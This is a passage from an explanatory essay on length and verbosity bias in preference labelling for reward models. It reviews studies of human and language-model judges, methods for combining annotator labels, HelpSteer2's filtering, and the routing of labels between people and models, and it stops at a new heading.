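The simplest test for a length preference is to count how often annotators choose the longer answer. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023) found that annotators tended to choose it in Anthropic's public preference data. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) analysed reward models trained on the same data and found that simple features, including length, each had weak effects. How often annotators choose the longer answer also depends on who is judging and what they are asked. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of model judges, human annotators favoured longer answers most often in Hindi, choosing them 85.6% of the time when judging relevance.

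Specialists also tend to prefer longer answers. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed 26,804 choices that more than 700 clinicians made between medical answers. The chosen answers were systematically longer, which the researchers call a verbosity bias.

They then tested how well different features predicted 5,168 of the choices. Length, clarity and completeness together gave a fit of 0.588 on a scale where 0 means no better than guessing. Accuracy and harmlessness gave 0.551, and all the features combined gave 0.731. The researchers describe the first group as surface features and conclude that these slightly outweigh safety. But completeness isn't really a surface feature of a medical answer. The two groups also overlap heavily, since their separate fits add up to 1.139, more than the combined 0.731. Clinicians who found an answer complete usually found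 it accurate too, so the analysis can't show which of these qualities they were choosing, and it can't isolate the effect of length.

Longer answers can be better because they contain more of what the reader needs. In Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury's *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a collection of preferences between answers to questions that call for an explanation, completeness and conciseness both predicted which answer people preferred, with weights of 0.41 and 0.17. People can want an answer to cover everything and to do so without wasting words. The first wish favours length and the second opposes it, so a correlation with length mixes the two. (About 70% of the sample behind these weights came from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, where voters may have had other reasons.)

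A correlation between length and preference doesn't by itself prove bias. If the longer of two answers is usually more complete, an annotator who never notices length will still choose it more often. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) makes the related point that suppressing length effects uniformly during training can remove informative content. To show bias, a developer has to show that annotators favour longer answers even when the extra words don't improve them.

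### Comparing answers of known correctness

The next test separates pairs by whether each answer is correct, using a check that doesn't depend on the annotators. Wu and Aji built their answers to allow such a check. They conclude that people and models rate answers with factual errors above answers that are too short, but their numbers support this only for some judges and some errors.

The table extends the earlier comparison to answers with minor errors and to two language models, GPT-4 and Claude-1, that judged the same answers. It gives the share of points that each 100-word answer is expected to win against the correct 50-word answer.

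| 100-word answer | Crowd annotators | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 67% | 68% | 90% | 82% |
| One minor error | 65% | 65% | 86% | 77% |
| Several minor errors | 59% | 49% | 65% | 68% |
| Several major errors | 58% | 31% | 21% | 40% |

Crowd annotators rated every long answer above the correct short one, however many errors the long answer contained. Experts rated only the long answer with a single minor error clearly above the short one. Both models penalised major errors but not minor ones.

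Whether it is reasonable to prefer a long answer with errors depends on how serious the errors are. In an answer about coping with stress, the minor errors included advice to sleep for ten hours and an invented meditation guide, while the major ones included advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day. Someone who finds the long answer otherwise useful may reasonably overlook the invented guide. Preferring an answer with the coffee advice is harder to defend, and the crowd's 58% preference in that case is the best evidence in the study that length can outweigh content.

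Cutting an answer from 100 words to 50 lowered crowd annotators' ratings by 93 points on average, across answers with and without errors. Adding several major errors lowered them by less, 66 points for long answers and 33 for short ones. Among experts, halving the length lowered ratings by 154 points on average, but major errors lowered them by 270 points for long answers and 197 for short ones. All these ratings are noisy, and agreement between crowd annotators and experts was close to chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.08).

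Wu and Aji also asked judges to rate accuracy separately from helpfulness and language. Crowd judges still gave correct short answers and short answers with major errors nearly equal ratings for accuracy. Experts told these apart, but they rated the correct long answers well above the correct short ones for accuracy (1180 to 1040), although neither contained an error. They may have counted missing detail as inaccuracy, or fuller answers may have seemed more reliable.

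A developer who sorts pairs by correctness using annotators' own accuracy scores will underestimate the effect of length, because those scores already include some of it. For example, annotators may rate a true paragraph about Canberra as more accurate than the one-word answer "Canberra", although both are equally accurate. The developer needs a reference answer or an independent check to sort the pairs.

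In a later comparison, clinicians chose an answer they had rated less accurate in only 2.1% of cases, which suggests that length rarely overrode a difference in accuracy they had noticed. This comparison has the same weakness as the earlier one, because the same person rated the answers and chose between them, and a clinician who liked an answer may have rated it generously. The figure also doesn't cover mistakes that nobody noticed.

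### Changing length while holding content fixed

The strongest test changes only an answer's length, which is easy to do with padding. In an earlier experiment that Saito and colleagues describe, researchers lengthened lists by repeating items. GPT-4 chose the padded list less than 10% of the time, while GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 chose it more than 90% of the time. The repeated items add no content, so content can't justify preferring the padded list. But few real detailed answers are padded so crudely, so passing this test doesn't rule out a subtler bias.

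*JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks closer to real work. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 complete 30 legal tasks, such as drafting a client email or analysing a court order, at three quality levels. They set the levels by asking for "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" performance on six qualities, including completeness and analytical depth. Fifty-one practising lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, then made 1,530 choices between answers from different levels.

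The lawyers chose the answer from the higher level 66.9% of the time. When lawyers scored the answers against detailed checklists, the higher-level answer scored higher only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. Choosing between answers seems to be a much better way to detect quality than scoring them against a checklist.

However, the higher-level answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons, and the typical excellent answer was twice as long as the intermediate one. A judge who always picked the longer answer would have scored far higher than the lawyers' 66.9%, so we can't tell from their score whether they were responding to quality or to length.

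Yang and colleagues then reversed the difference in length. They kept each excellent answer and had the model write a new lower-level answer that was longer than it by about as many words as the old one had been shorter. If the excellent answer had 1,000 words and the intermediate one 500, the new intermediate answer had about 1,500. Twelve of the original lawyers judged 300 of these altered pairs, all of which they had seen in their original form.

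| Comparison | Judgements | Excellent answer chosen when longer | Excellent answer chosen when shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent and good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

The 70.3% would have stayed the same if the lawyers had cared only about the intended quality, and would have fallen to 29.7% if they had cared only about which answer was longer. It fell to 43.7%, which is closer to the length-only figure, and the lawyers now slightly favoured the lower-level answers.

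The researchers turn this into an estimate by assuming that being longer helps the excellent answer as much as being shorter hurts it:

before = 50% + Q + L; after = 50% + Q − L

In these two equations, L is the advantage that goes with length, in percentage points, and Q is the rest of the excellent answer's advantage. Solving them gives 13.3 points for L and 7.0 for Q, so length accounts for about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage. The interval is wide, from roughly 43% to 94%, and doesn't allow for similarities between judgements of the same task. With lengths balanced, the excellent answer would win 57.0% of the time, not far above the 54.2% from the checklists. However, the two figures cover different sets of comparisons, and length may have affected the checklist scores too.

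The estimate also depends on how one measures a length gap. Changing the rival of a 1,000-word excellent answer from 500 words to 1,500 reverses the gap in words but not in proportion, since the excellent answer is first twice as long as its rival and then two-thirds as long. If the proportional gap is what matters, as in the length-slope model, the reversal was incomplete. For typical excellent and intermediate pairs, the model gives an average slope of about 0.86 per doubling. It attributes about 80% of the original advantage, measured in log-odds, to length, compared with 65% under the researchers' method.

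Both calculations assume that each doubling in length has the same effect, which may not be true. In the original comparisons, the lawyers chose the higher-level answer 64.0% of the time when the gap was smallest and 65.7% when it was largest, with slightly higher rates in between. They may have responded mostly to which answer was longer, and little to how much longer it was. If so, a model with a slope for each doubling would describe their choices poorly, and a developer should check whether a simple longer-or-shorter term fits her data better.

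Yang and colleagues are careful not to call the 66% a bias. A longer legal answer may contain more useful analysis, and good legal work may need space to deal with exceptions. When the model rewrote an intermediate answer at three times its length, it presumably added substance as well as words, so the new answer may have been better. The rewriting may also have changed quality in other ways. The experiment does establish that the lawyers' choices depended heavily on something that changed along with length. To rule out that the lawyers' standards had shifted in the meantime, another group would have to judge the unchanged pairs a second time.

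For the Canberra pair, a developer can separate length from content more cleanly by writing several versions of each answer. The six-word sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra." gives the same information as "Canberra." A padded version could reword that sentence repeatedly until it is as long as the paragraph on the city's founding. An annotator who prefers the padded version to the six-word sentence is responding to length. One who rejects the padding but likes the paragraph of the same length wants the facts. One who objects only to the one-word reply probably finds its tone abrupt.

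### Where model judges depart from annotators

Developers increasingly use language models as judges because they are cheaper than people. A model that favored longer answers only as much as the annotators it replaces would add no new distortion, so the useful comparison is between the model's choices and theirs.

Saito and colleagues compared GPT-4's choices with those of human annotators in Anthropic's data. GPT-4 usually agreed with annotators who had chosen the longer answer, but much less often with those who had chosen the shorter one. On a measure of this difference, where 0 means the model agrees with annotators equally often in both cases, GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) uses a similar measure for judges of answers about images: a judge's accuracy when the longer answer is the right choice minus its accuracy when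 the shorter one is.

Newer models show a smaller lean in long-form questions. Jahan and colleagues counted the cases in which a model and the human label disagreed:

| Model judge | Human chose shorter, model chose longer | Human chose longer, model chose shorter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 248 | 171 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 248 | 184 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 232 | 199 |

The researchers call the first two models biased towards length and Llama-4-Scout nearly balanced. But they don't report the base rate needed to interpret these counts, which is how often people chose the shorter answer across all pairs. If that rate were 59%, GPT-4o would produce about the same 248 to 171 split by making mistakes at random. Saito and colleagues' measure avoids this problem because it compares rates of agreement within each group.

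*PRIMEAPE* suggests that the preference for longer answers varies by model. Compared with human annotators, GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers by 11.3 points more and LLaMA-3.3-70B by 9.9 points more, while Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini favoured them by about two points less. Pairs that annotators had called a tie are especially informative, because people saw no overall difference in quality. When judges picked a winner in these pairs, they chose the longer answer in 68.7% of cases, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. A correct short answer beside an equally good detailed one is such a pair, so a developer who used these judges to break ties would add a preference for length that her annotators didn't have.

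Some results for model judges, like those for people, don't separate a preference for length from a judgement of content. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked medical answers, and in one set of questions an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places better on average. The analysis controlled for the question, the judge, the model that wrote the answer and the order of presentation, but not for how much correct medical information the answer contained.

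Tests with known right answers give better evidence. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* reports that judges were over 65% accurate when the more informative answer was misleading in 32% of pairs. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell to slightly above chance. The judges had apparently done well at first because the more informative answer was usually right. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) includes a more extreme test, in which the correct choice is a bare final answer and the wrong one is a long, persuasive chain of reasoning.

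Length doesn't affect models' choices in every task. *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) tested models that answered questions from supplied passages. When all the passages contained true answers, the models showed no significant preference for passages of over 300 words. But the task was to find a fact rather than judge which text was better, so the result doesn't show that the models would be free of length bias as judges.

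### Agreement when both answers are correct

There appears to be no published figure for how often annotators agree when both answers are correct and one is much longer, as in the Canberra pair. Wu and Aji had such pairs, but they collected about three expert judgements per pairing, too few to measure agreement. In Elhassan and colleagues' data, clinicians gave both answers the same accuracy score in about 37% of comparisons (roughly 1,900). However, equal scores can mean that both answers are wrong, and the researchers chose not to examine disagreement between clinicians.

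A developer could use a dataset with a separate correctness score to measure how often annotators agree on which answer is better when both are correct, if she has each annotator's labels and not only the averages. She would first verify both answers in each pair and keep the pairs in which both are correct. In HelpSteer2, the correctness score includes completeness, so if she skipped the verification and kept only pairs where every annotator gave both answers full marks for correctness, she would drop the pairs in which someone had marked a short answer down as incomplete. Those are the disagreements she wants to study, and without them agreement would look too high.

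She would then group the pairs by length gap, for example under twice as long, two to four times, and more than four times. For each group she would report how often annotators chose the longer answer, how often they agreed, and how often they repeated their own choices. The repeats are essential. Suppose half the annotators have Cleo's slope and half have Dan's, and two annotators picked at random judge each pair:

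| Length of longer answer | Choices of longer answer | Agreement between annotators | Annotators repeating their own choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as long | 55% | 50% | 55% |
| Eight times as long | 57% | 51% | 75% |

Annotators agree with each other about 50% of the time, and this hardly changes as the difference in length between the answers widens. At the wider gap, they repeat three-quarters of their own choices, which suggests that their disagreement comes from firm and opposite tastes rather than guessing.

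Records of how annotators chose may also help tell indecision from taste. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked how people read the two answers and asked them to give a reason for their choice, such as "more accurate" or "more concise". Annotators who went back and forth between the answers at least twice disagreed with others more often, which the study attributes to indecision. The link between giving the same reason and agreeing fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). A larger sample of verified pairs might show whether people who disagree about the answer "Canberra." also give different reasons, such as conciseness and helpfulness.

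## Combining, filtering and relabelling conflicting labels

When annotators choose different answers, a developer usually still needs one label per pair for training. She can take a vote, give some annotators more weight than others, discard the pair, or pay someone to judge it again. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) discusses whether developers should remove annotators who give too many unexpected answers, and whether to preserve disagreement or average it out. It finds that existing projects answer these questions in very different ways and often don't fully explain why. The choice matters for pairs like the Canberra one, because a method that overrides a mistaken vote for the paragraph can also override a sincere one.

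### Majority vote

If one answer in each pair is correct and three annotators each independently pick it 70% of the time, the majority is right 78.4% of the time. All three are right in 34.3% of cases (0.7³), and exactly two are right in 44.1% (3 × 0.7² × 0.3).

Now suppose that both answers are correct and that 60% of people prefer the short one. The arithmetic is the same, but the result means something different:

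| Annotators per pair | Majority is correct, if each annotator is right 70% of the time | Majority chooses the short answer, if 60% of people prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 60% |
| 3 | 78% | 65% |
| 5 | 84% | 68% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 98% |

Adding annotators makes the labels in the middle column more accurate but those in the last column less representative. When 101 people vote on each pair, a taste that 40% of people share appears in only 2% of labels. With one annotator per pair, the dataset as a whole would preserve the 60–40 split, but it would also include every annotator mistake.

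Even when there is a correct answer, voting usually helps less than you would expect from the middle column, because annotators make the same mistakes. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), 475 people checked whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time. If annotators that accurate made their mistakes independently, a majority of five would be right about 90% of the time. The sentences in the study had an average of 5.5 ratings each, but the majority was right only 80.6% of the time. Some sentences presumably misled most of the people who checked them. If most annotators believe that Sydney is Australia's capital, adding more annotators makes the wrong label look more certain.

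### Weighting annotators by estimated reliability

A vote counts a careless annotator as much as a careful one. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating how reliable each person is without knowing the correct labels. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used a version of it to combine the labels of two language models. Applied to short and detailed answers, the method works like this:

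1. Give each pair a provisional label, for example by majority vote. (The GitHub study started from 400 labels that people had checked.)
2. Compare each annotator's choices with the provisional labels. Estimate how often she chooses the short answer when it is better, and how often she chooses it when the detailed one is better.
3. Use everyone's choices and estimated error rates to recalculate the probability that the short answer is better in each pair.
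4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until the estimates stop changing.

If an annotator is equally accurate on both kinds of pair, her accuracy is a single number a, and step 3 becomes a weighted vote in which her weight is log(a/(1 − a)). An accuracy of 0.9 gives a weight of 2.20, and an accuracy of 0.6 gives 0.41. Five annotators with an accuracy of 0.6 have a combined weight of 2.03, so one annotator with an accuracy of 0.9 outvotes them. If all five disagree with her, the probability that she is right is 54%. An annotator with an accuracy of 0.5 has no weight, and one below 0.5 has a negative weight, so her vote for the paragraph counts as evidence for "Canberra."

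Estimating two error rates instead of one lets the method correct for an annotator's bias towards detailed answers. Suppose an annotator chooses the detailed answer 95% of the time when it is better and 60% of the time when it is worse. She chooses it only about 1.6 times as often when it is better (0.95/0.60), so that choice is weak evidence, while choosing the short answer is strong evidence because she does so eight times as often when the short answer is better (0.40/0.05). This works only if the developer records choices as "short" and "detailed" rather than "Response 1" and "Response 2".

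Dawid and Skene's method treats each pair separately, whereas CrowdBT, a model from 2013, builds reliability into the Bradley-Terry rule. Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, give its formula:

P(annotator k prefers A to B) = ηₖ · P(A preferred to B) + (1 − ηₖ) · P(B preferred to A)

The probabilities on the right come from the Bradley-Terry rule, and ηₖ is annotator k's reliability, between 0 and 1. If "Canberra." has an 80% chance of winning under the rule, an annotator with a reliability of 0.9 should choose it 74% of the time. An annotator with a reliability of 0.5 should choose it half the time whatever the scores are, so her choices don't affect the scores.

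An annotator who always picks the detailed answer will have a reliability near 0.5 if that answer is better in about half the pairs. CrowdBT then treats her as though she were guessing, and Bugakova and colleagues point out that it can't extract any information from such biased annotators. Their own model, factorBT, assumes that each annotator sometimes judges quality and sometimes reacts to an irrelevant feature, such as an answer's position on the screen. Suppose an annotator judges quality 70% of the time and otherwise picks the longer answer with probability 0.9. If the short answer should win 80% of the time on quality, she will choose the detailed one 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9, or 41%, of the time. The model can attribute the extra votes to length and still learn from her judgement of quality.

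To use factorBT this way, the developer has to decide in advance that length is irrelevant. That assumption is safe for a response's position on the screen, but annotators disagree about whether length should matter.

### When a taste looks like unreliability

All these methods assume that each pair has one better answer, so they count an annotator's consistent disagreement with the others as error. Suppose annotators judge 100 pairs. In 60 of them, one answer contains a factual mistake. In the other 40, both answers are correct, and most annotators prefer the short one, while one annotator, Cleo, prefers the detailed one. Each annotator records her own view 95% of the time.

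If the provisional labels follow the majority, the other annotators match them 95% of the time. Cleo matches 95% of the labels on the 60 pairs with a mistake but only 5% on the other 40, or 59% overall. Her weight is therefore 0.36 and theirs is 2.94, about eight times as much. Her low weight also applies to the 60 pairs with a mistake, where her judgement is as good as the others', so the developer discards most of her fact-checking along with her taste.

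Further rounds of the method won't correct this, because the new labels will agree with the majority even more closely. Having many annotators who share Cleo's taste won't help either if they are still a minority. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024), which combines people's preferences between examples of behaviour, recommends a weighting method that often beats majority vote when annotators make independent errors. The same weights can reveal a "cartel", a small group trying to steer the result away from the truth, but sincere annotators who all like detail would produce much the same pattern.

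Ivey simulated 150 annotators, 20% of whom belonged to a minority that disagreed with the majority on some items. As the share of disputed items rose, majority vote, Dawid and Skene's method and three of its successors became steadily worse at recovering the minority's view but remained accurate about the majority's. Estimates of annotators' competence from MACE, one of those successors, had a correlation of 0.58 with their true competence, compared with 0.81 for Ivey's model, NUTMEG, which estimates a separate correct label for each group.

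The simulation favours NUTMEG because it generated the data using the model's assumption that each group has one true view per item. NUTMEG also needs many labels per item to recover the views of small groups. With five labels per item, it recovered 92% of the views of a group that made up 30% of annotators, but it would have needed more than 15 for a group that made up 10%. On real data, it helped models predict how different groups rate politeness but made no significant difference for offensiveness.

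A developer may have no record of which annotators prefer detailed answers. Ivey mentions, but does not test, grouping annotators by how they label. A developer could form such groups using each annotator's length slope, if the annotators have judged enough pairs.

Before reducing an annotator's weight, a developer can also check her choices on pairs with a known factual mistake and show her some earlier pairs again to see whether she makes the same choices. Cleo would do well on both checks, unlike an annotator who clicks at random.

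### The HelpSteer2 filters

HelpSteer2 shows what happens when a project puts several of these ideas together. Wang and colleagues describe the following procedure:

1. Three annotators scored each answer.
2. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, two more annotators scored it.
3. The project kept the three scores that agreed most.
4. At least two people reviewed each annotation. The supplier removed the work of annotators whom it considered "untrusted" or who consistently disagreed with others.
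5. The researchers dropped a prompt if the remaining helpfulness scores for either answer still differed by more than two points.

Answers had 3.41 annotators on average, which implies that about a fifth of the answers needed the two extra people. The final step removed about 10% of the samples. Over the whole project, the supplier and the researchers excluded about half of all annotations.

Agreement, measured by quadratic-weighted kappa, rose at each stage:

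| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial collection | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After improvements (steps 2 to 4 and clearer guidelines) | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| After dropping wide spreads (step 5) | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

In their conference slides, Wang and colleagues credit the rise in kappa for helpfulness from 0.465 to 0.706 to making sure that annotators interpreted the guidelines correctly, and list removing outlying scores as a later step. Their paper gives more causes for the rise. During collection, they clarified how the guidelines applied to edge cases, kept only the closest three scores, and removed annotators who often disagreed. The last two changes would raise kappa even if nobody understood the guidelines any better, so we can't tell from the figures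 how much the clarifications helped.

To see why, suppose the first three annotators give an answer 0, 2 and 4, and the project asks two more, who give it 1 and 3. The average squared gap between two annotators is now 5. The developer can keep 0, 1 and 2, or 1, 2 and 3, or 2, 3 and 4, since these groups are equally close. Keeping any of them lowers the average squared gap to 2, and the answer passes step 5 because its scores now differ by only two points. But nobody has changed her mind or learned anything about the answer. The final score will be 1, 2 or 3, depending on how the developer breaks the tie.

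This kind of selection can produce perfect agreement even from random choices. If five annotators each toss a coin to choose between two answers, at least three will always match, so keeping the closest three gives a kappa of 1 over many pairs. The effect was much weaker in HelpSteer2 because its scale has five levels and most answers had only three annotators.

Keeping the closest three scores makes sense when the outlier is a mistake. The slides give the example of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 4, where the 4 raises the mean to 0.8 although four people thought the answer worthless. The rule is harder to defend when annotators split into camps. The answer "Canberra." received 4, 4 and 2, which the procedure would leave unchanged, with a mean of 3.33. If the third annotator had given it a 1, two more people would have scored it. If they had given it 1 and 2, the closest three scores would have been 1, 1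 and 2, with a mean of 1.33. The procedure would have discarded both 4s, although the mean of all five scores would have been 2.4.

### Choices that average to zero

For HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators compared two answers on a scale from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to 3 (Response 2 is much better), with no zero. Wang and colleagues again kept the three closest choices and dropped the 10% of tasks where these differed by more than two points. For example, they reduced −3, −1, 2 and 3 to −1, 2 and 3, then dropped the task because those three choices span four points. These two steps raised kappa from 0.489 to 0.843. The researchers then averaged the three choices, rounded to the nearest whole number and excluded the 22% of samples where the result was 0, which raised kappa to 0.878.

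The entire rise came from selecting among choices that annotators had already made. It doesn't mean that a new annotator would agree with the old ones more often, and 0.489 is the more informative figure for estimating that agreement.

Suppose two annotators slightly prefer "Canberra." (−1 each) and a third slightly prefers the paragraph-length answer (1). The choices differ by two points, so the task passes the first filter. Their average is −⅓, which rounds to 0, so the pair is dropped. A majority vote would have recorded a win for "Canberra."

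The filters remove every pair on which the three retained annotators chose different winners. If three choices fall on both sides of zero and differ by at most two points, they must be a mixture of −1s and 1s, and the average of any such mixture rounds to 0. If all three fall on the same side, their average is at least one point from zero. The counts are consistent with this, since 7,118 of the 9,125 samples that passed the first filter remained for training and validation, a loss of 22%.

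In many of the discarded pairs, the answers probably differ mainly in how much detail they give, though this is an inference that Wang and colleagues did not report. When one answer is wrong, annotators who notice the error have a reason to prefer the other, often strongly. When both are correct, annotators are more likely to express slight preferences in opposite directions, especially since the guidelines reserved "slightly better" for minor differences and matters of taste. Zhang and colleagues also found that verbosity was the most common cause of disagreement in HelpSteer2. But they left out pairs on which every preference was slight, so their result applies more to the pairs that the first filter removes than to those that round to 0. Other pairs may round to 0 because the two answers are nearly identical.

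Researchers could test the inference with *HelpSteer3-Preference*, which uses the same filters but includes the zeros in its public release. They could check whether pairs with two verified answers differ more in length among the zeros. Wang and colleagues interpret a wide spread of choices as a sign that a task was "overly subjective" or that annotators had missed something important. Dropping a pair loses a record of taste if the task was subjective, but if annotators missed something, the developer could have corrected the label instead.

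HelpSteer3-Preference has a kappa of 0.890 after filtering, and agreement among its science and programming specialists was almost the same as among its general annotators. Wang and colleagues compare the 0.890 with 0.878 for the older dataset, which they list with all 9,125 samples. But the 0.878 excludes samples labelled zero. Including them lowers it to 0.843, so if the newer figure includes zeros, the improvement is larger than the comparison suggests.

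This doesn't mean that filtering made the data worse for training. A Llama 3 70B reward model scored 88.8% on RewardBench when trained on HelpSteer2 and 66.1% when trained on the original HelpSteer. But HelpSteer2 also had better answers, different prompts and more annotators, so the comparison doesn't show that the filters caused the gain.

### The cost of seeking high agreement

Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested the effect of selecting training pairs by annotator agreement. They used a dataset of human choices between summaries of Reddit posts, published by Stiennon and colleagues in 2020. They took the pairs that more than one annotator had judged and built four training sets of 2,000 pairs each: those with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a mixture that matched the range of agreement in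 the original data, and a random sample. They trained a reward model on each set and tested each model on 1,267 other pairs.

The mixed set produced the most accurate reward model and the low-agreement set clearly the least accurate. The researchers then compared the models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries. The table gives Kendall correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and measure how similarly two sets of scores rank the same items:

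| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Mixed | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Selecting for high agreement gave the best results on facts but worse results on structure and choice of content. This is plausible because annotators who notice a factual mistake have a clear reason to agree, while what belongs in a summary is more debatable. When the researchers used the reward models to train a small summarisation model, the mixed set again gave the best results, measured by word overlap with reference summaries.

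Much of the difference between sets may be due to chance. Gooding and Mansoor acknowledge that the random set had nearly the same range of agreement as the mixed set, yet the two sets' correlations for factual consistency were 0.69 and 0.35. If two similar samples can differ that much, the gap between the mixed and high-agreement sets is weak evidence about the effect of agreement. The random test pairs also resembled the mixed set more than the high-agreement set, which may have given the mixed set an advantage.

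The poor result for low-agreement pairs is more convincing, because it holds on every measure in the table. When annotators split almost equally on a pair, the choice of a single winner is close to random. The result supports leaving evenly divided pairs out of ordinary training on winners and losers, but not removing every pair on which someone dissented. Gooding and Mansoor suggest labelling obvious pairs automatically and saving annotators for difficult ones, and they name conciseness as one of the harder qualities to label.

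### Discussion and expert relabelling

A developer can ask people to resolve a contested pair instead of discarding it. Gooding and Mansoor report that annotators in Stiennon and colleagues' project agreed 72% of the time, and that taking the most common choice of three annotators raised this to 77%. Agreement among the project's researchers ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to 80% on the easiest, and rose to about 95% when they discussed the comparisons with each other.

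In a discussion, unlike a vote, one person can point out a mistake that the others missed. But people may give way to a confident or senior colleague, so 95% agreement doesn't show that 95% of the labels are right. If the aim is to separate errors from taste, the participants should be free to finish without agreeing, so that the developer can record any remaining disagreement as a diverging preference.

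Few projects publish what their labels cost, but *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, gives enough detail for an estimate. Annotators earned $16 an hour and spent about 180 seconds on each choice, so each choice cost about 80 cents. Four choices for each of 1,752 pairs cost about $5,600 in wages. At that rate, a ten-minute discussion between three people costs $8 per pair, the same as ten more choices. If a project excludes half its annotations, as HelpSteer2 did, each annotation it keeps costs twice as much.

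Experts cost more, partly because they take longer. The specialists who compared long-form answers spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question, which would cost $4 to $8 even at $16 an hour. That can be worth paying for a paragraph with a doubtful medical claim, but it makes little sense for the Canberra pair, where anyone can check the facts and an expert's preference about detail counts no more than anyone else's.

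### Routing pairs between people and models

A cheaper approach is to let a language model label the easy pairs and to pay people only for the rest. Jain and colleagues tried this with their fact-checking task. Their model searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times, and they used the share of matching verdicts as its confidence. When confidence was 0.62 or lower, they replaced the model's verdict with the majority verdict of human annotators.

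The model alone was right 87.7% of the time, and letting people decide just 280 of the 1,918 sentences raised this to 89.3%. On those 280, the model was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time. At the study's average of 25 ratings an hour, checking only these sentences takes about 60 hours, compared with about 420 for all of them. The researchers chose the 0.62 threshold because it worked best on these same sentences, so the gain would probably be slightly smaller on a new set.

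Showing annotators the model's search results and evidence raised the combined accuracy to 91.3%. When they also saw its verdict and confidence, they relied on the model too much. Even the evidence stopped helping once they had practice.

Preference data needs a different signal, because a pair may have no verified answer. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) have a language model label every pair. They then train a reward model on those labels and rank the pairs by how strongly it agrees with them. Pairs near the top keep their labels. At the very bottom, where the reward model strongly prefers the rejected answer, the method reverses the labels without human review. People judge the pairs just above these, and the cycle repeats with the corrected labels.

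Xu and colleagues report that they matched the quality of full human annotation on Anthropic's preference data and the Reddit summaries with 6–7% of the human work. For 10,000 pairs at 80 cents each, that would cut the cost of human labelling from $8,000 to about $500, not counting the cost of running the models. Models trained on this data outperformed models trained on the fully human-labelled data, perhaps because the human labels contained mistakes.

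The saving depends on the language model's errors looking unusual. If its labels consistently favour longer answers, the reward model will learn the same bias and agree with those labels with high confidence, so few of the affected pairs will reach a person. The method has people check a sample of the high-confidence labels, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data, or fewer than ten pairs in 10,000. That is enough to reveal a model that gets the task wrong, but not one with a moderate bias towards length. A larger random sample, grouped by difference in length, would be a better safeguard.

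*Skywork-Reward-V2* also concentrates on pairs that its reward model gets wrong, but starts from human judgements. For each human-checked pair, it retrieves eight similar unchecked pairs if the reward model picked the wrong winner, but only two if the model gave the right winner a probability of 80%. Language models then label the retrieved pairs, using similar human-checked pairs as examples. If the people who checked those examples preferred short answers, the language models will probably extend that preference to many pairs that no person has seen.

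Routing doesn't always save many human labels. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, studied how to divide a fixed budget of human labels between tasks when a model supplies the rest. Compared with giving every task the same number, their method needed up to 22.7% fewer human labels in one case and 4.5% fewer in another. *ACT as Human* (2025) uses a second model to estimate where the first has made mistakes, and sends the most likely mistakes to people until the budget runs out. Both methods aim to recover a correct value, so neither is naturally suited to pairs on which people disagree because their tastes differ.

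A model's confidence that Canberra is the capital doesn't show how many users want the paragraph. If a developer sends pairs to people only when the facts are in doubt, a model alone would decide the Canberra pair, which is a matter of taste. She therefore needs a second rule that selects pairs whose answers are both correct but differ greatly in length. One expert is enough to settle a doubtful fact, but these pairs need several ordinary annotators, and the useful result is the share who chose each answer.

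## Training on labels that contain errors

Votes, filters and second opinions catch some mistaken labels, and the developer trains on the ones they miss. The harm depends on how many mistakes remain and whether they favour one kind of answer. Mistakes that affect short and detailed answers equally weaken what a reward model learns, but mistakes that mostly favour detailed answers can lead it to score them above better short ones.

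### Random flips

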